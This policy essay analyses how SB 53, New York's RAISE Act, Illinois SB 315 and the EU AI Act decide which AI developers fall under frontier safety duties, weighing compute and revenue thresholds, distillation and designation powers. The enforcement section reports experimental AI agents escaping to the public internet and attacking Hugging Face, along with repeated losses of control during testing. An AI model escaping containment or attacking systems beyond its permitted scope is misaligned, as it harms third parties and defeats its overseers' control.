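# Identifying which AI developers are at the frontier for safety regulation

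## Why a safety law must decide who is at the frontier

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union's AI Act includes such duties. California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York adopted the RAISE Act. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to use what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the same core template. The strictest duties in these laws apply to a small number of developers, so each law needs a coverage test, the rule that decides which developers or models its duties apply to. A badly chosen test can make a law ineffective even if its duties are sound.

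### What the laws require

*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, lists the obligations that recur in the California, New York and EU rules: transparency reports, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reporting. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), for example, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". This document explains how the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally.

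The framework concerns catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

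Companies were writing such frameworks before any law required them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) traces them to voluntary commitments that developers made in Seoul. It cites a survey of twelve published policies by the evaluation group METR, which found that nine set capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the core of these documents as "if-then commitments", under which the developer takes a specified measure if a model reaches a defined level of capability.

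Illinois went further by requiring an annual independent audit starting January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditors check whether a company has followed its own framework. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped in later negotiations, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights in *Show Your Work* (2026). The case for audits is that published documents alone aren't enough to tell whether a company is doing what it promised. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff.

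### Why the duties fall on a few developers

Scrutiny of that depth costs money, and Brundage and colleagues accept that a startup might give up on launching a product if it can't afford even a light audit. California's legislature wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that new legislation may then be necessary. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe the principle as proportionality, meaning that obligations should match the risk. American banking law similarly imposes heavier supervision on banks with $250 billion or more in assets.

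There is also a technical reason to identify frontier developers. Toner and Fist, drawing on workshops at two Washington research centers, expected new capabilities to appear first in models that take enormous computing resources to develop, which few companies can afford. A government that watches those companies gets early notice of abilities that will later be common. This approach helps much less with fraud, deepfakes or discrimination, which do not depend on the best models. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, argues that those harms need their own laws.

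Toner and Fist noted that "frontier" has two meanings. It can mean the most advanced models at a given time, so a model drops out of the category as better ones appear. It can also mean any model above a fixed level of danger, which stays in the category however old it gets. The difference matters because a model that can help build a weapon today will still be able to in three years, when it is far behind the best models. Toner and Fist preferred the first meaning because they mainly wanted governments to understand what was coming.

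Brundage and colleagues also use a moving definition, which covers general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model that outperforms all those that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. If progress stalled for a year, hardly any new model would meet the Forum's definition, although existing models would be as dangerous as before. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise defines the frontier by capability, without setting a numerical threshold. That is reasonable for research, but a company's lawyer could not tell from such a definition whether the company has to file a report. Brundage and colleagues think this is partly why legislators turn to cruder measures.

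### Models, weights and compute

SB 53 defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, can produce many kinds of output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Chat assistants and coding agents run on such models. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Some developers keep the weights secret and sell access to the model. Others release open weights, which let anyone download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. A developer cannot recall these copies once people have downloaded them.

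Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need about a year to reach 10^26, the compute figure in SB 53. Legislators use training compute because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Models that make smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks.

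Two practices weaken the link between training compute and risk. The first is using more compute when a model answers, which can improve its answers but isn't counted in training totals. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found that none of them covers it. The second is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which transfers much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the ways around a threshold, and adds that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical means of checking the compute figures that developers report.

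### Two kinds of error and four kinds of property

A coverage test can make two kinds of error. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a legal definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulation, given the law's objective, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. Over-inclusion violates proportionality, and under-inclusion makes the law ineffective. Heim and Koessler describe a trade-off in which a low compute threshold risks over-inclusion and a high one risks under-inclusion. But this assumes that the metric roughly tracks the danger. If it does not, a test can make both errors at once, and moving the threshold only replaces some errors with others.

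Lawmakers therefore have to choose a metric before they can set a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues, in a report that Governor Gavin Newsom requested, sort the candidate metrics into four kinds. The table gives an AI example of each kind, a comparable threshold from another field, and when a developer can know the figure.

| Property of | AI example | Comparable threshold elsewhere | When the figure is known |
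|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees, or revenue | Firms with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from US workplace-injury records | At any time |
| The cost | Training compute, or money spent on training | US air-pollution permits for plants emitting 100 or 250 tons a year | As an estimate, before training |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After training |
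| The impact | Number of commercial users | Extra EU duties for platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to start from the purpose of the law. If the aim is to prevent misuse of a dangerous capability, test results for that capability are the natural measure. If the worry is that much of society will depend on one model, the number and type of users are more relevant.

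The group was most skeptical of general company measures such as headcount, which could miss important AI developers. DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer, had built highly influential models, and even OpenAI and Anthropic could look like minor businesses by headcount. The same measures would also cover very large firms from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. The group would use training compute, if at all, as a first filter. It found model tests and user counts more promising in principle, but saw no agreement on which tests to trust, and noted that a developer may not know how many people use its model, especially if the weights are open.

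### What a good test needs

Developers should be able to know in advance whether a law binds them. Schuett derives this requirement from the EU principle of legal certainty and from the American doctrine against statutes so vague that people must guess at their meaning. A compute threshold meets the requirement well, because a company budgets for compute before training starts. Test scores are a poor basis for a threshold because the company learns them only once the model exists, too late to change how it handled the training data.

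The test should also be hard to evade. Toner and Fist recall the American rule that banks report transactions above $10,000, which led customers to split large sums into smaller ones. Heim and Koessler reply that a compute threshold is harder to evade, since a developer who uses less compute generally gets a weaker and so less risky model. That was a good answer in 2024 for models trained from scratch, but it is weaker where distillation is available. Evasion is easier still if companies judge their own status. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide whether it applied to them and met with widespread "null compliance".

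The duties must also apply before the danger arises. Thieves can steal a model's weights before release, and a company can run a powerful model internally for months without selling it. A threshold based on the number of users would apply too late to address either risk.

A test should stay valid as the technology changes, which is difficult for any fixed number. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, while better algorithms have kept lowering the compute needed for a given level of performance. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more and more developers, while the models that fall below it also become more capable. Finally, the test should take few resources for both the regulator and the company to run. Adding up the operations used in training takes far fewer than seriously evaluating whether a model could help make a pathogen.

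No single property meets all of these requirements. The measures that assess danger most directly tend to be the slowest and most expensive, so Heim and Koessler propose using compute to select models for a closer look and evaluations to decide what safeguards they need. Toner and Fist describe two ways a law can provide for this closer look. It can start narrow and give the regulator further criteria for adding models, or start broad and let companies show that they should be exempt.

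### Four developers to test the tests against

Four types of developer, each with a real example in late 2026, expose different weaknesses in a coverage test.

Established leaders are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, names their recent public models as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Neon. Almost any plausible test covers these companies, but it may not cover models that the public cannot use. Sexton reported in May 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting their latest models to selected organizations because the models were skilled at cyberattack and defense. A leader may also have stronger models that it has not released at all.

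Some labs have money, talent and chips but little or nothing to sell. The clearest case is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), co-founded in 2024 by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. According to *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, the company had raised $7 billion before a July 2026 deal with Nvidia, had no revenue, and showed 33 associated members on LinkedIn. SSI expects Nvidia's investment to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) suggested in late August that a first product might be close. A revenue test will miss SSI until a product earns substantial revenue, however capable its models become.

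A low-cost follower stays some distance behind the leading developers, spends far less, and releases open weights. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is an example. Such a developer may fall below thresholds for compute, spending and revenue, yet its models can spread more widely than a leader's, and users can remove the safeguards.

Some large companies, such as Amazon, have vast revenue and plenty of computing power, but their models are not among the best. Sexton's list of seven frontier models in May 2026 included none from Amazon, though it included models from the much smaller Mistral and DeepSeek. Amazon has nonetheless published its own frontier safety framework. A test based on company size would cover Amazon automatically. Whether that makes the test too broad depends on how much weight one gives to Amazon's current models and how much to its capacity to catch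 up.

### How competition authorities judge firms without sales

Merger control is the review of company mergers by a public authority such as the European Commission or the US Federal Trade Commission. Companies planning a large enough deal must notify the authority and wait for its decision. The authority assesses whether the deal would weaken competition and may clear it, require conditions such as the sale of a business, or try to block it. It usually starts by identifying which products customers treat as substitutes and what share of sales each firm has.

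That method fails for a firm with no sales. A biotechnology company with a drug still in trials has a market share of zero, yet it may be the only serious threat to the maker of the leading treatment. If that maker buys the company, it has less reason to bring the new drug to market quickly, since each sale might replace a sale of its existing treatment. Economists call the extreme case, in which the buyer shuts the project down, a killer acquisition. To identify important competitors without relying on sales, authorities have therefore had to list research projects by stage of development, read the companies' internal documents, and ask rivals and customers which firms they take seriously.

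A safety regulator assessing Safe Superintelligence has a similar problem and could use much of the same evidence. But the regulator needs to identify developers that could cause serious harm, whereas merger authorities look for competitors. A lab that gives away a model capable of guiding an attack may have little commercial importance, and a firm with an excellent narrow product may be a strong competitor but pose no catastrophic risk.

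## California's SB 53: training compute and annual revenue

SB 53 uses two of the four kinds of metric that Bommasani and colleagues distinguished. Training compute, a measure of cost, determines whether the law covers a developer. Annual revenue, a property of the company, determines whether a covered developer owes the full set of duties. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same test, so any fault in it now affects three states.

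### The two-step test

The statute, which the legislation archive AGORA reproduces, relies on three definitions. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material change the developer makes to an existing foundation model.

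A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and has used or intends to use the amount of computing power that defines a frontier model. A company can therefore come under the law on the first day of a training run. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies or people that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it.

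| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Report on releasing a frontier model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The same |
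| Public statements | Nothing materially false about catastrophic risk | Also nothing materially false about compliance with its framework |
| Frontier AI framework | Not required | Write, publish, follow and review every year |
| Risks from internal use | Not required | Send the state summaries of any assessment, by default every three months |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, and notice of employees' rights | Also an anonymous internal channel |
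| Civil penalties under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The lighter tier requires very little of smaller developers. Their release reports contain little that a product page would not, and a lab that never releases its model does not have to publish one. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the act, although employees can sue over retaliation.

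### How the bill changed

State senator Scott Wiener had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and created a state board that could update that scope. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous. SB 53 kept the compute threshold he had criticized but reduced developers' duties.

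Legislators narrowed SB 53 further in September 2025. Their amendments raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and shortened the report for frontier developers under the revenue threshold. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

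Another amendment removed the Attorney General's proposed power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The final law instead requires the Department of Technology to review the three definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature. Bommasani and colleagues had urged policymakers to keep a way of updating the numbers and, if necessary, replacing the metrics. SB 53 provides for regular review, but the legislature must pass another bill to change the definitions.

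### New York, Illinois and a federal draft

New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, reports that it combined a similar compute threshold with a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, and that it also covered distilled models. These smaller models were covered if they cost at least $5 million to build, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Amendments in March 2026 replaced the $100 million minimum and the coverage of distilled models with California's language.

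Dropping the cost floor probably improved the test. As computing gets cheaper, a floor in dollars would gradually have exempted models that still exceeded 10^26 operations. Dropping the coverage of distilled models removed the only provision in any of the three state laws that directly addressed a well-known way around a compute threshold.

Illinois's SB 315 also uses California's definitions. The states differ mainly in the duties they impose. New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours and allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois also requires an annual audit. Sharing one definition saves companies from working out their status three times, but any developer the definition misses is left out of all three laws.

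In 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that uses the same 10^26 threshold and would block states from regulating AI model development for three years. Unlike the state laws, the draft would count a company as a frontier developer only if it also had more than $50 million in revenue.

### The case for compute

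Because of scaling laws, training compute predicts capability better than most things a regulator can observe from outside. The relationship is loose for any single model, but a developer using a thousandth of a leader's compute is still unlikely to match the leader by training from scratch.

The compute threshold also lets SB 53 apply its duties during training, because a company has to reserve chips and electricity months ahead. A law based on test scores or user counts cannot do this.

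Small developers can also tell without legal advice that SB 53 does not apply to the models they train from scratch. A startup with a few hundred A100 chips would need decades to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations.

An outsider can often make a rough estimate too. The standard formula for the main phase of training is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments in the training data. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software calculates how to correct the error. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, in which case the formula counts only these "active" parameters.

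Take a model with 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

This model is a frontier model under SB 53. If it were trained on 33 trillion tokens instead, the total would be 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. Adding slightly more than 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, about one percent extra, would then put it over. There is no reason to expect these versions to differ in danger, but any numerical threshold has that defect, and developers can at least tell which side of this one they are on.

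### What a fixed compute threshold misses

The threshold of 10^26 operations has little justification. Maldonado traces it to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, issued when no model on the market had been trained with that many. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado concludes that a rule meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred.

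These are counts of models, and one company may account for many of them, so there will be fewer regulated developers than models. Fewer still will be in the heavier tier. Legislators also had reason to expect growth, because the committee's analysis cited a projection that by 2030 some models would use 10,000 times the training compute of 2023.

Whether the list's growth is an error depends on which meaning of "frontier" the law should use. SB 53's findings refer to the "very most advanced" systems, and which systems those are changes over time. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, the rate that Heim and Koessler estimated, a model that barely crossed the threshold in February 2025 would have less than a tenth of the largest run's compute by December 2026 and would no longer be at the frontier in that sense. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk sets a fixed level of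 harm, and for that purpose a growing list may be correct. Under SB 53, a developer that "has trained" a frontier model also remains a frontier developer even if it stops training new ones.

Over-inclusion costs less in California than it would elsewhere. Maldonado calls it a compliance tax and mentions risk frameworks, audits and reports, but California requires no audit, and a frontier developer below the revenue threshold writes only the short report. The same imprecise definition will cost more in Illinois, where an auditor will have to examine every large frontier developer each year.

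Better algorithms produce the opposite error. Suppose they halve the compute needed for a given level of ability each year. A year after the 1.2 × 10^26-operation model above was trained, another developer could match it with 6 × 10^25 operations and not count as a frontier developer. Lowering the threshold would cover that developer, but it would also cover older, weaker models that used the same compute less efficiently.

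Distillation is harder to deal with because it can produce a large gap at once. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) warns that a developer could train a large "teacher" model and then distill it into a smaller "student" with similar abilities that escapes the law. This worry is partly overstated, because training the teacher already makes the company a frontier developer, and if the company is large, its framework must cover the teacher. But the student is not a frontier model, so the company can release it without a transparency report, and SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving such models.

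The larger gap concerns companies that train on the outputs of another company's model, known as the teacher. They don't use the compute that trained the teacher, so they may never become frontier developers. Curl suggests counting that compute toward the student model's total. This would close the gap, but it could also make a three-person company a frontier developer for training a small model on a chatbot's answers. RAISE's abandoned $5 million floor for distilled models was a reasonable way to spare such companies.

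Open-weight models raise a similar problem. Curl imagines Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively, fine-tuning one for customer service. If Qwen's original training counts toward the compute threshold and is large enough, Airbnb becomes a frontier developer, and its revenue from travel bookings makes it a large one. If the original training doesn't count, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could build near-frontier products on open models and face little oversight.

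The statute supports both readings. Its definition of a frontier model includes the original training run, so Curl thinks the total is probably cumulative. But its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", and Airbnb would have used very little. Airbnb might also be unable to calculate the cumulative total, since Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's training compute. Curl would count the cumulative total but cover only companies with a substantial AI development business. That is sensible, though the statute would need to define "substantial".

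Newer training methods also weaken the link between compute and capability. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, but an operation there may add much more or much less capability than one in the original training run. The law does not count compute used to run the model, although Maldonado notes that much of the compute behind reasoning models now goes into answering queries.

### Compute as a first filter

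Defenders of compute thresholds have a good reply to most of these objections. Heim and Koessler proposed compute only as a first filter, to select models for closer review. Many false positives are acceptable at that stage because the review removes them.

SB 53 follows this design in part. A large frontier developer has to set capability thresholds, assess its models against them and describe what it will do if a model exceeds them. Training compute determines which developers must run these assessments, and how much more they have to do depends on the results. A company whose model is large but harmless can report that in a fairly short document.

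The reply does not address false negatives, because a model that the filter rejects never gets the closer look, and no California official can order one. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets a lower threshold of 10^25, lets developers rebut the presumption that follows from crossing it, and gives the regulator other grounds for covering a model.

SB 53 considers a developer's training compute first and then its annual revenue, which does not measure what its models can do. A frontier developer with $400 million in annual revenue falls below the revenue threshold, so the law does not require it to assess its model for catastrophic risk, however much compute it used to train the model.

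### What revenue measures

Revenue has some advantages as a criterion. Companies already calculate it, accountants check it, and changes in training methods cannot make it obsolete. It also roughly indicates which developers can afford safety and compliance staff. The committee explained the two tiers as a way to put stricter duties on "better-resourced" developers, and the statute requires the Department of Technology to keep the definition of a large frontier developer focused on "well-resourced" ones.

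Revenue measures sales, but an AI lab's resources can also come from investors. Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars and is well resourced by any ordinary definition, yet SB 53 places it in the lighter tier at most because it has no revenue. The revenue threshold therefore fails even as a measure of resources, regardless of how dangerous the company's models might be.

The revenue test also lags because it uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A lab that launches its first product in January 2027 and earns $3 billion by December remains in the lighter tier until January 1, 2028. During 2027, it could release several frontier models without publishing a framework or a risk assessment. That is a long gap in a field where a year separates one generation of models from the next.

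SB 53 also counts the revenue of everyone who controls the developer, so a lab with no sales falls into the heavier tier immediately if it belongs to a profitable group, but not if it is independent, even with the same staff and chips. Nvidia's investment in Safe Superintelligence would change that lab's tier only if it gave Nvidia control, and an investor can supply most of a lab's money and computing power without controlling it. The law does not define "control", so two companies could plausibly disagree about whether a minority stake with board seats or veto rights qualifies, and most of the law's duties depend on the answer.

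### Which developers end up in the wrong place

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are in the heavier tier, as they should be. Their current models and revenues clearly put them there, and the law's provisions on internal use also cover their unreleased models.

The revenue threshold fails most clearly with Safe Superintelligence. If the company has begun a training run above 10^26 operations, which is plausible given the compute it expects from Nvidia, it must report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers. But it does not have to explain how it secures its weights or manages the risks of using its own model, even though a lab with no product uses its models only internally. The Great American AI Act would make this worse, because its $50 million revenue floor would exclude a lab without sales from the definition of a frontier developer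 altogether, and the state laws that cover the lab now could lose their force.

A low-cost follower such as Moonshot AI can fall outside the law. A model with 50 billion active parameters would need more than 330 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, over eight times the data in the example above. Efficient training and distillation help such a developer improve its models while staying well below the threshold, and if it gives its weights away, a revenue test would not cover it either. California's legislature foresaw this problem and left it to later legislation. That decision may have been defensible in 2025, but it is less so once such models can do what the leaders' models could do when legislators wrote the law.

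Amazon poses a smaller problem. Its retail sales put it in the more heavily regulated tier as soon as it trains one model above the compute threshold, even if that model is far behind the best. But Amazon has already published a safety framework and can easily afford to maintain it, so covering the company costs little and gives the state some warning if Amazon catches up. Under Curl's cumulative reading, Airbnb would be a much worse case of over-inclusion because it has no evident plan to build frontier models.

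The compute threshold misses capable companies that follow the leaders, and it may catch companies that only adapt other people's models. The revenue threshold then exempts a rich lab with low revenue from most of the law's requirements. Changing either number would not fix these problems. Even the earlier bill's $100 million revenue threshold would have missed a lab with no sales. Replacing revenue with spending on AI development, as a later federal bill does, would be a more direct fix.

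### Enforcement and review in 2026

California's first major dispute over a frontier developer involved OpenAI, which SB 53's test had classified correctly. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

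This is understandable given the definition of a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm generally has to reach the scale of a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer can count without physical harm, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The September 2025 amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, a requirement the federal draft would drop.

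Attorney General Rob Bonta pursued the case anyway, serving a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued, accusing the company of inadequate safeguards and of obstructing the investigation (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which apply to businesses of any size, regardless of training compute. The complaint alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

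These general laws still apply to developers that a coverage test misses, but usually work after something has gone wrong. They would not have required a small lab to write down beforehand how it contained its experiments.

Bonta has also introduced a bill with state senator Josh Becker to limit how much computing power the largest labs can devote to AI that improves itself. It would apply to the "five fastest-moving labs", according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). A test based on rank keeps the number of regulated companies constant, which solves the problem of the growing list, but it would also leave out the sixth lab, however dangerous its models were.

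California's official review of SB 53's definitions is still under way. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments on all three by June 1, 2026. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and in August the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed none as filed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

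The department can recommend a test based on capability, according to the committee's analysis, but such a test fits the statute's criteria poorly. The department must consider whether developers can learn their status before training, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also consider similar thresholds elsewhere and align with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. Compute does well on the first two criteria, while a capability test does badly on both. Compute is weakest on outside verification, because outsiders can estimate it from parameters and tokens only when the developer discloses them.

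## The EU AI Act: a presumption that can be rebutted and a power to designate

Like SB 53, the EU's AI Act starts with training compute, but its threshold creates only a rebuttable presumption. A developer whose model is above the threshold may try to prove that the model should not count. The European Commission may also add a model below the threshold by formally designating it.

Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The coverage test determines which companies have additional duties. The company responsible for a model "with systemic risk", which the Act calls the "provider", must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and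 maintain adequate cybersecurity, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

### From a definition to a number

The test starts from capability. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* quotes Article 3(64), under which a model has high-impact capabilities if they "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises whenever someone builds a better model, which makes it the moving meaning of "frontier" that Toner and Fist described. It is also vague, and the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge points out that the Commission keeps wide discretion over which models are the most advanced and what it takes to match them.

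*Article 51* gives two conditions, either of which is enough. A model meets point (a) if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks (standardized tests). It meets point (b) if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that a model meets point (a) if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

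A model below 10^25 could therefore still meet point (a) on its measured abilities, and its provider would have to notify the Commission. But the provider would first have to compare its model with its rivals' best and conclude that it was just as capable. There is no agreed test for this, so a company that wants to avoid the heavier duties can easily conclude that its model falls short.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It does this by delegated act, a measure the Commission adopts itself but the European Parliament or the member states can block.

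### Notification, rebuttal and designation

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting point (a), or of learning that it will. The second trigger matters more in practice because, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, companies plan their compute in advance.

The provider can submit arguments with its notification that the model meets the condition but "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated. A video generator that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train but cannot write working code might be a good candidate for this exception. The case for a second-rate chat model is less clear. The definition of high-impact capabilities favors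 the provider, but the word "exceptionally" suggests that the Commission should not excuse every model that trails the leaders.

The Commission can also bring models under the rules by designating them, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It weighs the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* first lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. For compute, the Commission may also look at the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training. The remaining criteria are the model's benchmark results, including how autonomous it is and what tools it can use; its reach in the EU market; and its number of registered end users. The law presumes a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

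The annex covers three of the four kinds of metric that Bommasani and colleagues distinguished (cost, model and impact) but not the general size of the company. It sets no weights, and no single criterion is necessary. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment.

Under Article 52, a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a model's designation after six months if it has new, detailed reasons, and again six months after a refusal. The article sets out no equivalent for a model that was classified through the presumption and has since fallen far behind. This may be right if the danger does not fade as the model ages, but it fits poorly with a definition based on the most advanced models.

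### Alerts from the scientific panel

To compensate for the regulator's limited knowledge, the Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. *Article 90* allows the panel to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The second ground lets the panel flag a model that the compute threshold missed.

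The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, which is at least 31 votes on a full panel. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or require corrective measures. If it decides to do none of these, it closes the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the office can restart the wait by asking for more information. Any designation that follows has no deadline.

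Panel members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation provides pay only for tasks that the AI Office requests. If they first need a company's confidential data, a third of the members must support the request, and the office can refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate. These rules protect companies from frivolous accusations. They also make it likely that an alert will be based on what experts can learn from public access to a model and will come after the model's release.

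### How the guidelines count compute

How well a threshold works depends on how the operations are counted. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), adopted as C(2025) 5045, give two methods of estimation in their annex. The architecture-based method uses the model's size and training data, like the formula applied to SB 53 above. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' rated speed and the share of that speed they achieve. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 10,000 of the A100 chips mentioned earlier would reach 10^25 operations in about 93 days.

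The total covers more than the main training run. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. Counting synthetic data does little to address distillation, because generating it takes little compute. Suppose a teacher model with 500 billion active parameters writes 10 billion tokens of training text. At about two operations per parameter per token, that takes 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the threshold. Nearly all the compute behind that text went into training the teacher.

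Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interprets the guidelines as also adding a larger model's compute to the total of a model distilled from it. This would close a gap that California left open, at least when a company distills its own model and knows how much compute the larger one used. Curl's similar proposal for California risked covering tiny companies, but in the EU such companies could at least try to rebut the presumption.

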